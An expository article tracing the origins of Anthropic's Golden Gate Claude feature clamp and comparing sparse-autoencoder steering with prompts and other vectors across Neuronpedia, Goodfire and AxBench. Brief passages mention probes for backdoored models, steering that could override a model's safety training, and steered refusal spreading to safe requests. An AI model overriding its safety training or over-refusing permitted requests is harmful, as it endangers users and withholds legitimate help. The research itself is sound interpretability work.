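Cunningham was the first author of the Pythia paper and had joined Anthropic's team by April 2024, when he helped write its monthly update. His most important credit is for checking, with Adly Templeton's help, that dictionary learning would work on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. Anthropic's first paper had used MLP neurons. He had mostly worked on residual streams in Pythia, so he brought relevant experience to one of the main differences between Anthropic's two SAE papers. This is stronger evidence of an outside contribution than the similarity between the designs, but it doesn't show that the choice was his idea. The statement credits him only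 with testing it, and Anthropic had considered the residual stream in 2023.

MacDiarmid had written most of the main library code for activation addition. By 2024 he was also the first author of an Anthropic study of directions in activation space that predict when a deliberately backdoored model is about to misbehave. The contribution statement doesn't list him among the people who built the steering interface, but he and Lindsey worked together on using trained classifiers to find features, and he supplied examples for Lindsey's experiments. The two probably discussed how to steer a model, but there is no public record of what MacDiarmid told him.

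Everyone credited in the statement with steering examples, except Lindsey, had co-written an earlier paper that Templeton and colleagues cite for steering. This is the best evidence that the experiments drew on experience from earlier projects. It is weaker evidence that the tool did, because someone can contribute an example by choosing a feature, a prompt and a strength in an interface someone else built.

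McDougall's case is weaker. His open-source viewer displays SAE features much as the browser Anthropic published with *Towards Monosemanticity* does, so the influence probably ran from Anthropic to him. Chen and Adam Pearce built the feature display for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and McDougall has no credit for steering.

In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the contrastive activation addition paper, and three others for help with a dataset of unsafe code. This confirms that he was in contact with the team, but not that they discussed steering.

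### What was public before May 2024

The contribution statement has no dates, so it is unclear when Lindsey built the steering interface. It must have existed by 21 May 2024, when the paper came out with results from it. Lindsey could have started building it before the model's public release in March, because Anthropic's researchers could have worked with the model earlier.

| Public by | Work | Relevant step |
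|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Activation addition | Steering a language model with a contrastive vector |
| September 2023 | Pythia paper | Giving SAE features values from another prompt |
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Holding one SAE feature at a fixed value while the model writes |
| December 2023 | Contrastive activation addition | Steering a chatbot at every token of its reply |
| March 2024 | *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Setting SAE features to zero in a classifier |
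| April 2024 | Google DeepMind's update | Steering with one SAE feature |
| April 2024 | Anthropic's update | Doubling SAE features in a four-layer model |

In Anthropic's April update, Lindsey described an experiment that comes between the pinned samples and the clamp. He wanted to test whether the model actually uses SAE features, which might make sense to people even if it doesn't. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he took examples on which it was active, multiplied its activation by 0 or by 2, ran the rest of the model on the changed vector, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

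If *s* is the multiplier, the edit is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (s-1)\,f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

With *s* = 0 this removes the feature, and with *s* = 2 it adds the feature's contribution a second time. Lindsey then compared the damage with that from other changes to the activations, including random ones. He added a stronger baseline because SAE directions are likely to lie where the activations vary most, so a random direction might do less damage simply because it lies in a part of the space that matters less to the model's output. The model responded to changes in the features significantly more than expected by chance. Lindsey called the results preliminary, but concluded that the SAE directions were "high-leverage 'levers'" for influencing the output.

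Doubling a feature could not have produced Golden Gate Claude, because doubling has no effect where the feature is inactive. In the small example from earlier, feature 1 is at 2 in the vector (5, 4, 1), so doubling it gives (7, 4, 1). In (3, 4, 1) the feature is at zero, so doubling it changes nothing. Clamping the feature at 10 turns both vectors into (13, 4, 1). Multiplying the bridge feature could therefore have made the model dwell on the bridge when it came up, but it would have done little or nothing to a recipe for pretzels.

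The experiment is useful as evidence because of its source. Lindsey, who made the steering interface, wrote that he was following the procedure from *Towards Monosemanticity*. So Anthropic's team had already edited SAE features in the residual stream of a multilayer model and held features at fixed values during text generation before it published its work on clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its SAEs had reached several million features.

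The clamp keeps whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, as *Sparse Feature Circuits* had done. Lindsey, Cunningham and three colleagues reviewed that paper in the April update and listed returning the reconstruction error to the model among its main contributions. Anthropic's formula for removing a feature had already left the error in place in October 2023, so they could have taken this part of the method from the paper but did not need to.

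The same review covered a study in which outside researchers made GPT-2 Medium less toxic by steering it with several kinds of vector. So Anthropic's interpretability team was reading about steering that month, whatever its tool was based on. The review didn't include DeepMind's post, perhaps because the team had finished writing before 19 April or was covering only a selection of work.

DeepMind's post appeared 32 days before *Scaling Monosemanticity*. If Anthropic had got the idea from it, Lindsey and his colleagues would have had about a month to make the interface, run the experiments, prepare the diagrams and finish the paper. That might have been possible for such a simple edit, particularly if the SAEs were ready, but it seems unlikely because the team was already doubling features.

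### From research tool to public demo

The contribution statement dates from two days before Golden Gate Claude went online, so it covers the research tool but not the public version. In its unsigned announcement, Anthropic explained what it wanted people to see, but not who suggested opening the model to the public, who chose the bridge, or whether the demo used Lindsey's interface or separate code written for the company's chatbot.

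In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Ameisen recalled that the team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and "just like set it to always be on". He joked that if you then asked Claude for two plus two, it would answer with four Golden Gate Bridges. He presented the intervention as a way to prove that the researchers had understood the feature. If a model writes in a certain direction when it is about to discuss the bridge, then artificially writing in that direction should make it discuss the bridge.

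He added that the team later realised it "wasn't really like a Golden Gate Bridge feature" but one for being in awe of the bridge's beauty. This would explain why the model praised the bridge warmly instead of only mentioning it. The earlier tests could easily have missed this, because Claude 3 Opus had rated whether text was about the bridge, not whether it was admiring. But the feature was also the most active one on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article in several languages, a dry description of a suspension bridge. Awe may therefore describe the feature's effect on the output better than what activates it. The warmth may also have come partly from Claude's usual enthusiasm, which the clamp directed at the bridge. Ameisen did not say how the team had reached its conclusion.

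Batson had also explained the experiment to the public a week after the demo, on *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), an episode of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork. Both men were co-authors, but the contribution statement mainly credits them with tracing how features affect one another and the output, not with the steering interface.

Anthropic's other descriptions explain more clearly why the team tried steering. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) says the experiments were meant to verify what the features stood for, and that their success led the company to consider steering as a practical method. Templeton and colleagues likewise wrote that they wanted to establish that features had the expected effects, not to improve steering for its own sake. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* instead describes Golden Gate Claude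 as possibly "pointing the way to a future" in which users have much more control over AI models, and then discusses the potential benefits for businesses.

This order of events fits what the team did in 2023, when it pinned features to check their labels. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, set out to control what a model writes. Golden Gate Claude looks more like activation addition than the research behind it does, because a public demonstration is mostly about the output.

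### Internal growth, borrowing and parallel development

Earlier versions of the clamp, made by some of the same people, suggest that it grew out of Anthropic's own research. Henighan had pinned features for a paper in October 2023, Lindsey followed that paper's procedure in April 2024, and Jones extended code that the team already had. An internal origin would also explain why the team measured a clamp's strength in multiples of a feature's highest activation, since the pinned samples had used the highest observed value. It does not explain how the team first thought of changing activations to change text. Turner and colleagues had published activation addition in a blog post in May 2023, nearly five months before the pinned samples. Olah and Tristan Hume, who both co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, commented at some point on a draft of the activation addition paper.

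Borrowing would explain the citations, the contrastive baseline, and the presence of MacDiarmid and Cunningham, but it doesn't explain the details of the tool as well. The clamp's most distinctive property is that it holds a feature at one value whatever the input, and Anthropic had published that before any of the outside groups discussed here. The lack of an acknowledgement is also weak evidence against borrowing. Anthropic has credited smaller outside contributions, so it would probably have credited a specific outside design for the steering interface. But people are less likely to acknowledge an idea they picked up gradually from papers, drafts and conversations with colleagues, and they may not remember where it came from.

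The groups could also have developed similar methods independently because they started from the same earlier work. Anthropic, like Turner and colleagues, traces steering to image generators, and everyone who trained SAEs was using a form of dictionary learning. The simplest way to change one SAE feature is to change its activation, so two groups with no contact would probably write down the same formula. The resemblance between DeepMind's anger feature and Anthropic's bridge feature is therefore poor evidence that either group borrowed from the other.

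Parallel development is a less convincing explanation of the whole practice, because the groups commented on each other's drafts, reviewed each other's papers and sometimes hired each other's authors. It best explains the arithmetic, while internal growth better explains the tool and the decision to hold a feature at a fixed value. Borrowing most plausibly contributed the general idea of steering a language model through its activations, and the experience that MacDiarmid and others brought with them.

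If a dated first version of Lindsey's interface turned out to be older than 19 April 2024, the interface could not have come from DeepMind's published post. The date would not settle whether the work drew on activation addition, which was public before Anthropic had published any experiment that steered a model with SAE features.

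## Neuronpedia and other public steering tools, 2023 to 2026

The public could talk to Golden Gate Claude for 24 hours, but only Anthropic could choose the feature and its strength. Neuronpedia, a website that the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets anyone choose both for models with public weights. The site hosted sparse autoencoder features before the demo, but it could have influenced the demo's steering only if it also offered steering before 23 May 2024.

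### From a game to a library of features

Lin built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes an early experiment that asked the public to explain what the neurons responded to, and that grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read text that activated a neuron, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. A language model scored each new explanation with the OpenAI method that Cunningham and colleagues had applied to SAE features. Each score cost Lin about 24 cents of his own money, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and later to ten.

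The game collected more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Players could see the existing explanations and add one only when they thought they could improve on them, so this result doesn't show that people explain neurons as well as GPT-4 does. Lin eventually decided that the game served too narrow a research question.

Neuronpedia changed direction in early 2024, after Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, published SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with about 295,000 features in total. Lin uploaded roughly 3,000 features from each of the model's 12 layers without asking first, then told Bloom in a comment on his post. Bloom began helping to plan the site, and Lin credits him with its shift from the game to tools for researchers.

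Lin added what he called the "Anthropic dashboard" for Bloom's features. A dashboard on Neuronpedia is a page about one feature, showing the text that activates it most, the words it makes more likely and how often it is active. Lin produced many of these pages with SAE-Vis, Callum McDougall's Anthropic-style viewer. Neuronpedia was therefore already using Anthropic's way of displaying features before Golden Gate Claude went online.

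### When steering began

Neuronpedia did not yet offer steering in February 2024. In a funding request posted on Manifund that month, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin wrote that the site could plausibly support "sampling with features pinned (steering with features)". Anthropic had used the word "pinned" for the same thing in October 2023, so he may well have had its experiment in mind. He planned a report on browsing, testing and searching for features for 1 July, and one on more advanced functions for October.

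It is unclear when Neuronpedia first offered steering. The site dates its API, which lets other programs use its data and models, to March 2024. In a later account of the early-2024 change of direction, Lin called it the world's first "interpretability and steering API". If the API included steering from the start, it preceded Golden Gate Claude by about two months. But Lin was summing up more than a year of work and may have been describing what the API had become. His forum comments up to 13 May 2024 mention testing features on new text and searching for them, but not steering. This is weak evidence that steering was not yet available, since most of the comments answer players of the game or researchers whose features he had uploaded.

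The earliest dated page with steering is the Neuronpedia demo for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs released in July 2024. That date is for the release as a whole, and Neuronpedia could have added steering later. The site most likely first offered steering in the summer of 2024, after the Golden Gate Claude demo. A spring launch is possible, but no dated source confirms it.

An earlier launch of Neuronpedia's steering tool would change little about the origin of the clamp, because Anthropic's own pinning experiment came first. At most, Neuronpedia could have given Anthropic the idea of letting the public try a steered model. The only explicit comparison between the two is in Neuronpedia's user guide, *Steering*, which introduces the function as like Golden Gate Claude, except that people can use any feature on the site.

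### Steering a model on the site

A user picks a model, searches for a feature by its description and sets its strength with a slider. A positive strength pushes the output towards the feature and a negative one pushes it away. The user then sends a message and sees the ordinary model's reply on the left and the steered model's reply on the right.

Visitors to Golden Gate Claude saw only the altered model. Neuronpedia also shows a reply from the unsteered model, which makes it easier to tell the effect of steering from the model's usual behavior. But two unsteered replies can also differ, because the model normally chooses each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to 0 makes it always choose the most likely token. Researchers who want more than a few examples can use the API, which returns both replies and allows 240 steering requests an hour.

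By default, the site adds the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by the strength, at each token it steers, instead of clamping the feature. In the guide's example for programmers, the strength is 38.5 and a separate setting multiplies all strengths by 4, so the site adds 154 times the direction.

Users can choose two other methods. "Orthogonal Decomp" multiplies the part of the activation vector that lies along the chosen direction and leaves the rest alone. "Projection Cap" stops the activations from going past a limit along the direction. In the small example from earlier, feature 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0, 0), and the methods compare with a clamp as follows:

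| Edit | (3, 4, 1) becomes | (5, 4, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector at strength 10 (default) | (13, 4, 1) | (15, 4, 1) |
| Multiply the part along the vector by 2 | (6, 4, 1) | (10, 4, 1) |
| Cap the part along the vector at 4 | (3, 4, 1) | (4, 4, 1) |
| Clamp feature 1 at 10 | (13, 4, 1) | (13, 4, 1) |

Neuronpedia's multiplying method gives a different result from Lindsey's doubling experiment, though the two look similar. Doubling feature 1 turns (5, 4, 1) into (7, 4, 1), because the feature contributes only 2 of the 5 along its direction. Neuronpedia's method doubles the whole 5, including the part that comes from feature 2.

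Unlike clamping, adding a vector doesn't require the encoder, so Neuronpedia can use the same method for directions that users upload, such as contrastive steering vectors, which have no encoder. That would be a sensible reason to make addition the default, though Neuronpedia doesn't explain its choice.

*Easily Evaluate SAE Steered Models with EleutherAI*, a guide to testing steered models with software from the research group EleutherAI, includes an example in which adding to a feature and clamping it would give very different results. The user lists features and strengths in a file and runs a command. The example adds 240 to a feature that, according to its description, was found on Neuronpedia and makes a model talk about dogs and obedience. The 240 is meant to be twice the feature's maximum activation, so the maximum is about 120. On a token where the feature is already at 120, adding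 raises it to 360, while clamping would set it to 240. Adding therefore makes the feature strongest where the text is already about dogs.

### Gemma Scope

The dog feature comes from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, its family of open language models. DeepMind released the SAEs to the public, for models that anyone could download, whereas Anthropic had withheld its own SAEs in May 2024. Neuronpedia hosts the Gemma Scope SAEs with labels and a steering demo. The explainer by Hussein and colleagues, published by Google PAIR, also includes the demo and lets readers try different features and strengths.

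The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries on Neuronpedia have about 16,000 features each. In a map of one of them, Google PAIR found that many features were about programming, and thought this probably reflected the training data. Other dictionaries have about 65,000 or 131,000 features, far fewer than the 34 million in the dictionary with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

A small dictionary is unlikely to have a feature for a particular bridge. If the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet also held for Gemma Scope, a dictionary with 16,000 features would probably include concepts that come up at least once in about 16,000 tokens. It might include dogs, but almost certainly not the Golden Gate Bridge. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold comes from a different model and different training text. People who want to copy the demo have to search the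 available features, as dlouapre did on Neuronpedia for *The Eiffel Tower Llama*.

Google DeepMind has since released a much larger set for Gemma 3. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million features across ten models. These include features from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The total is spread over many dictionaries, so any single dictionary is not necessarily more detailed than Anthropic's.

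### Goodfire's Llama models

On 25 September 2024, four months after Golden Gate Claude, the interpretability company Goodfire released a preview that let people chat with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and change its features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* is the clearest evidence that an outside steering tool used Anthropic's methods. Goodfire used the training settings from Anthropic's April 2024 update, except for the weight of the sparsity penalty (λ), which it tuned.

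This was a cautious choice. Newer kinds of SAE did better on some measures, but Goodfire was concerned that some of their features seemed to be active very often. Investigating this would have delayed the preview.

Goodfire edited features the same way Templeton and colleagues did, and also kept the reconstruction error. It credited its training settings to Anthropic, but not this method. *Sparse Feature Circuits* had also kept the error, and the arithmetic is simple enough that Goodfire could have worked it out without either source.

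Goodfire trained its SAE on a million real conversations with chatbots because features learned from web text didn't transfer as well to chat. The company suspected that many features that affect a chatbot's replies are active on the special markers between conversation turns, and web text lacks these markers. (Neuronpedia lets users choose whether to steer them.) Adding web text and other sources to the training data produced a wider range of features, but more of them were dead, and they seemed less suitable for steering even when their meaning was clear.

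To help users choose a feature to steer with, the preview also showed which features had contributed to a given word in the reply. It subtracted the average score of all tokens from the score of the chosen token, then calculated how quickly this difference changed with each feature's activation. Subtracting the average excluded features that raise the scores of many tokens at once. Marks and colleagues had used a similar method to find features to remove from a classifier.

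Goodfire limited every edit to between −1 and 1 times the highest activation in the text sample it used for labelling. It reported meaningful changes in the output within this range, which was far below the strength Anthropic had needed for the bridge feature. Steering may have been easier because users could start from features that were already affecting the reply, whereas Anthropic's clamp had to bring the bridge into conversations about something else. The models and SAEs also differed, so the two ranges are hard to compare.

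Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire suggested that a concept might build up over several layers, in which case an SAE at one layer captures only part of it and later layers add the rest unchanged. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but preventing a behaviour often meant setting several features to negative values. The sparsity penalty may be part of the reason. The penalty is the same for two features at half strength as for one at full strength, so it does little to discourage near-duplicates, which can keep a behaviour going after a user turns one of them down. If the same is true of Claude 3 Sonnet, making it obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge was easier than preventing it from mentioning the bridge would have been.

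Later in 2024, Goodfire released a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B through an API. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes how the model answered a question about the Andromeda Galaxy when the company turned up a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude rated each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it showed the intended behaviour.

| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
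| 0.4 | A few elements of pirate speech |
| About 0.5 | The style shifts fully |
| 0.6 | Most facts correct, but not the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with some figures in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong |

The reply at 1.4 still got a high score, because Goodfire had not asked Claude to check the facts. A test of whether steering works can therefore miss a serious loss of accuracy. Similarly, the saved conversations with Golden Gate Claude show that the model could hold a conversation, but not how often the clamp made it wrong about other subjects. Goodfire's experiment covers only one question and one feature, and the company did not know how steering damaged the model's recall of facts.

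Goodfire also removed features it considered harmful. Counting dead features, it removed about 30% of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those in its SAE for the 70B model. A public tool with every feature available could have let any user override a model's safety training, as Anthropic did when it clamped a scam email feature.

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire published the weights of both SAEs. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* again names Anthropic's April update as the starting point. The larger SAE takes its input from layer 50 and has about 121 features active at a time. Goodfire had found that smaller and sparser dictionaries than usual were better for steering, while larger ones were probably better for detecting what a text is about. A small dictionary may still lack the feature someone wants.

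By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated its demo and API, but people could still steer with the larger SAE on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia announced support for it in November 2025 in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, and steering was available from 22 November.

### Anthropic on Neuronpedia

Lin made Neuronpedia open source on 31 March 2025, releasing the code and more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models and over 60 million features. Researchers can run a private copy with their own model and SAEs, or keep the website's interface and replace the server that runs the model. To show how easy the code was to adapt, Lin had an AI coding tool build a small steering app from it with a single prompt.

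Lin thanked OpenAI's Superalignment team, but not Anthropic, for especially important contributions. In June 2025 Neuronpedia described a circuit-tracing project as its first collaboration with Anthropic. The two organisations therefore probably did not work together on steering in May 2024, although individual researchers may have been in touch.

The project used Circuit Tracer, a library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. It draws a graph of how features in earlier layers contribute to later features and to the model's next word. Neuronpedia users can make these graphs from their own prompts. In August, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could also steer features from the graph. They can test a link by changing the earlier feature and checking whether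 the output changes as the graph predicts, which is close to Anthropic's original reason for clamping features. The announcement also included a joint post on circuit research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

In January 2026 Neuronpedia and Anthropic opened a demo of the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations related to a chatbot's usual persona. The demo shows the ordinary Llama 70B beside a version whose activations are limited along that direction, and Chanin and colleagues invited readers to try to make the limited version misbehave. Golden Gate Claude's activations had been changed to make it stranger, while the limit in this demo was meant to make the model less likely to drift into harmful or sycophantic replies.

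Anthropic's later releases on Neuronpedia include Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text; HeadVis, which displays attention heads; and the Jacobian Lens, which also lets people steer or swap concepts. By 2026, Anthropic was also helping to fund the site.

The site now holds more than five terabytes of data, and visitors can search more than 50 million features and vectors. Its models range from GPT-2 Small to recent open models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it hosts SAEs from companies including OpenAI and Alibaba. It lists no Claude model, so visitors cannot amplify the feature Anthropic used for Golden Gate Claude.

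## How clamped features compare with prompts and other steering vectors, 2024 to 2026

Researchers could steer language models before anyone had trained a dictionary of features on one, and most chatbots will talk about a bridge if prompted to. People have claimed that a dictionary's features steer better than prompts or contrastive vectors for the same concept, and that a dictionary contains useful directions nobody would have thought to look for. Nearly all the tests published since May 2024 concern the first claim.

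### Anthropic's seven cases

Templeton and colleagues made the first comparison in an appendix to their paper. They chose seven features that had already steered Claude 3 Sonnet in line with their labels, and that they could find quickly using one or two positive and negative examples. They ran the model on those examples, some of the negative ones written specially, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then subtracted the average for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones to get a contrastive vector. They added multiples of this vector to the model's activations and adjusted the strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsense and raising it when nothing changed.

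The contrastive vectors worked about as well as the features for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. They failed for the other five: secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

This comparison favors features because it included only cases where features had worked, so the contrastive vectors could at best tie. Suppose each method works on 30% of concepts, independently of the other. On seven concepts chosen because features work, features will succeed on all seven and contrastive vectors on about two. The result is therefore what one would expect from two equally good methods. A fair test would also include concepts where the contrastive vector might work and the feature might not.

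The vectors were also weak versions of the method, because they were made from one or two examples, while Rimsky and colleagues had averaged over hundreds of pairs or more. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that methods that don't use features might do as well or better with more examples. They expected features to be valuable mainly for uncovering abstractions that people had not thought to specify, and left a rigorous comparison to future work.

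The seven cases do show that an SAE's dictionary can sometimes provide a good steering direction when there are too few examples to make a good vector. Both methods started from much the same text. The vector method built a direction from it, while the SAE method used it to pick one from millions that the SAE had learned from far more data. Similarly, Google DeepMind's anger feature steered GPT-2 XL better than the prompt pair that led to it.

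### Bias features and the cost of strength

In October 2024 Anthropic published its first systematic measurements of feature steering. Its researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, using factors from −20 to 20 for each. They followed the May paper's method, so these factors are presumably multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

The researchers first looked for steering strengths that left the model usable. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. They were surprised to find the same range for all 29 features. PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, gave a similar result.

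*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what happens outside the range. The researchers had the model complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to 5, it chose "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a mostly female profession. At 12, it greeted the user and began to talk about elementary school teachers.

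The bridge feature clamped at 10 times its maximum is well outside this range. It was not one of the 29 features, and Anthropic did not disclose the strength used in the public demo, but Golden Gate Claude would probably have done worse on an exam than the ordinary model. That would matter for a product, though it hardly mattered for a one-day demonstration.

Even within the safe range, a feature's label did not reliably predict its effect. Moving the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, perhaps because the model began to treat everything as related to gender. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. Anthropic pointed out that it had labelled features by the text that activates them, which doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output.

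The political tests allow a rough comparison between feature steering and prompting. Anthropic asked the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, both while steering features and after giving it one of five prompts per topic describing views from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. The table shows how much the share of conservative answers changed between steering strengths of −5 and 5, and how much it differed between the prompts with the lowest and highest results. Anthropic reports the feature results as percentages, evidently meaning percentage points.

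| What the researchers varied | Change in anti-abortion answers | Change in anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for opposing abortion | 50 | 22 |
| Prompts about abortion | 70 | 35 |
| Prompts about immigration | 22 | 51 |
| Feature for immigrants taking jobs | not stated | 4 |

Clamping the anti-abortion feature also changed the model's answers on immigration, by a little under half as much as it changed answers on abortion. Prompts about abortion had a similar side effect, changing immigration answers exactly half as much as abortion answers. The effects of prompts were also not perfectly predictable. The model gave 83% anti-abortion answers when the prompt described general opposition to abortion, but only 68% when it described strong opposition. Anthropic concluded that neither method was clearly better, and described the comparison as limited.

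The feature for immigrants taking jobs changed answers about immigration less than a fifth as much as the abortion feature did. Someone who relied on labels to choose a feature for changing those answers would therefore have picked the weaker one.

The tests covered only 29 of millions of features, and Anthropic estimated accuracy from just ten sampled answers per question, which added noise. Anthropic also steered the model while it processed the question, so a feature could have changed the model's interpretation of the question as well as its answer.

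Work on a different model supports the finding that steering can reduce a model's abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse more safe ones. The steered model's scores for factual recall and reasoning fell too. It refused none of the questions on those tests, so refusals cannot explain the lower scores.

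### Aiming a vector at a feature

If a feature's label doesn't reliably predict its effect, one remedy is to measure the effect. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used an SAE for this. They had a model write many short texts with a steering vector and many without, then fed all the texts back through the unsteered model and recorded the SAE's feature activations. The effect of the vector is the difference between the two averages:

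$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(\mathbf{x})]$$

Each entry of **y** measures how much more or less active one feature is in the steered texts. The group worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features.

Steering with some features mostly increased other features. One feature responds to the name of a month, but only after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, which fits, because the year comes next in a date. A label such as "months" would be accurate for researchers and users who want to detect dates, but would mislead anyone who wants the model to talk about January. Another feature responds to "say" and makes "hello" more likely.

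Chalnev and colleagues then turned the measurement around and looked for a vector that would have a chosen effect. They measured the effects of 50,000 directions from a larger dictionary and fitted a linear rule to predict the effect $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ of any steering vector **x**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}M + \mathbf{b}$$

The column $M_j$ is the direction that most increases feature *j* in the output for a given length of vector. The constant **b** holds effects that steering tends to have whatever the direction. To aim at feature *j*, they used

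$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \lambda\,\frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\lVert M\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

with λ = 1, and rescaled the result to length 1. The second term steers away from the common side effects.

For example, suppose a model has two dimensions and two features. The column for London is (3, 4), the column for an unwanted common feature is (0, 2), and **b** is (0, 1), so steering in any direction adds 1 to the unwanted feature. Steering along London's column, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), would raise London by 5 and the unwanted feature by 2.6. The correction subtracts (0, 1), which leaves (0.6, −0.2), or about (0.95, −0.32) after rescaling. This vector raises London by about 1.6 and the unwanted feature by about 0.4. London gains less, but the ratio of its gain to the unwanted feature's rises from about 2 to about 4, and one can increase the steering strength.

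The researchers compared these vectors with SAE features and contrastive vectors on nine topics. The model continued the words "I think" 256 times for each setting, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rated how well the text fitted the topic and how coherent it was. They converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. These are the best scores over all strengths:

| Topic | Contrastive vector | SAE feature | Targeted vector |
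|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Weddings | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Average of all nine | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Features and contrastive vectors performed almost equally on average, with features doing better on five topics and worse on four. The anger feature did slightly worse than the contrastive vector here, so Google DeepMind's result on GPT-2 XL does not hold for every model and every way of making the vector.

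The targeted vectors did better than the other two methods on seven of the nine topics. The targeted method uses the SAE for measurement instead of adding one of its decoder directions to the model, and it required tens of thousands of measurements that the other two methods did not need. The improvement was clearest for London, which neither of the simpler methods made the model mention, even at high strengths. At very high strengths, the targeted vector made the model write only about London's fashion shows and art exhibitions.

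Chalnev and colleagues tested base models, which continue text instead of answering users, and could steer them only toward concepts that had a feature in the dictionary. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* describes a later method that combines their approach with contrastive activation addition.

### AxBench

The evidence most damaging to SAE steering came in January 2025 from *AXBENCH*, a paper by Wu, Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University. It compared a dozen ways of making a model include a concept in its replies. The researchers used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with two billion and nine billion parameters, steered each at two layers, and drew 500 concepts for each layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features.

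GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training replies containing the concept, which were contrasted with 72 ordinary replies from the model itself. The SAE feature did not need these examples because it came with the label. For the prompting method, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction to mention the concept, which was placed before the user's request.

GPT-4o mini also acted as judge. It gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. The averages over both models are:

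| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 |
| SAE feature with the matching label, clamped | 0.088 |

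The prompt's lead was even bigger on the larger model, where it scored above 1.07. Contrastive vectors had a smaller advantage over SAE features, beating them on 59% of concepts when ties count as half. ReFT-r1, the group's own new method, did much better than either, which shows that a single direction can steer far more effectively than these features did.

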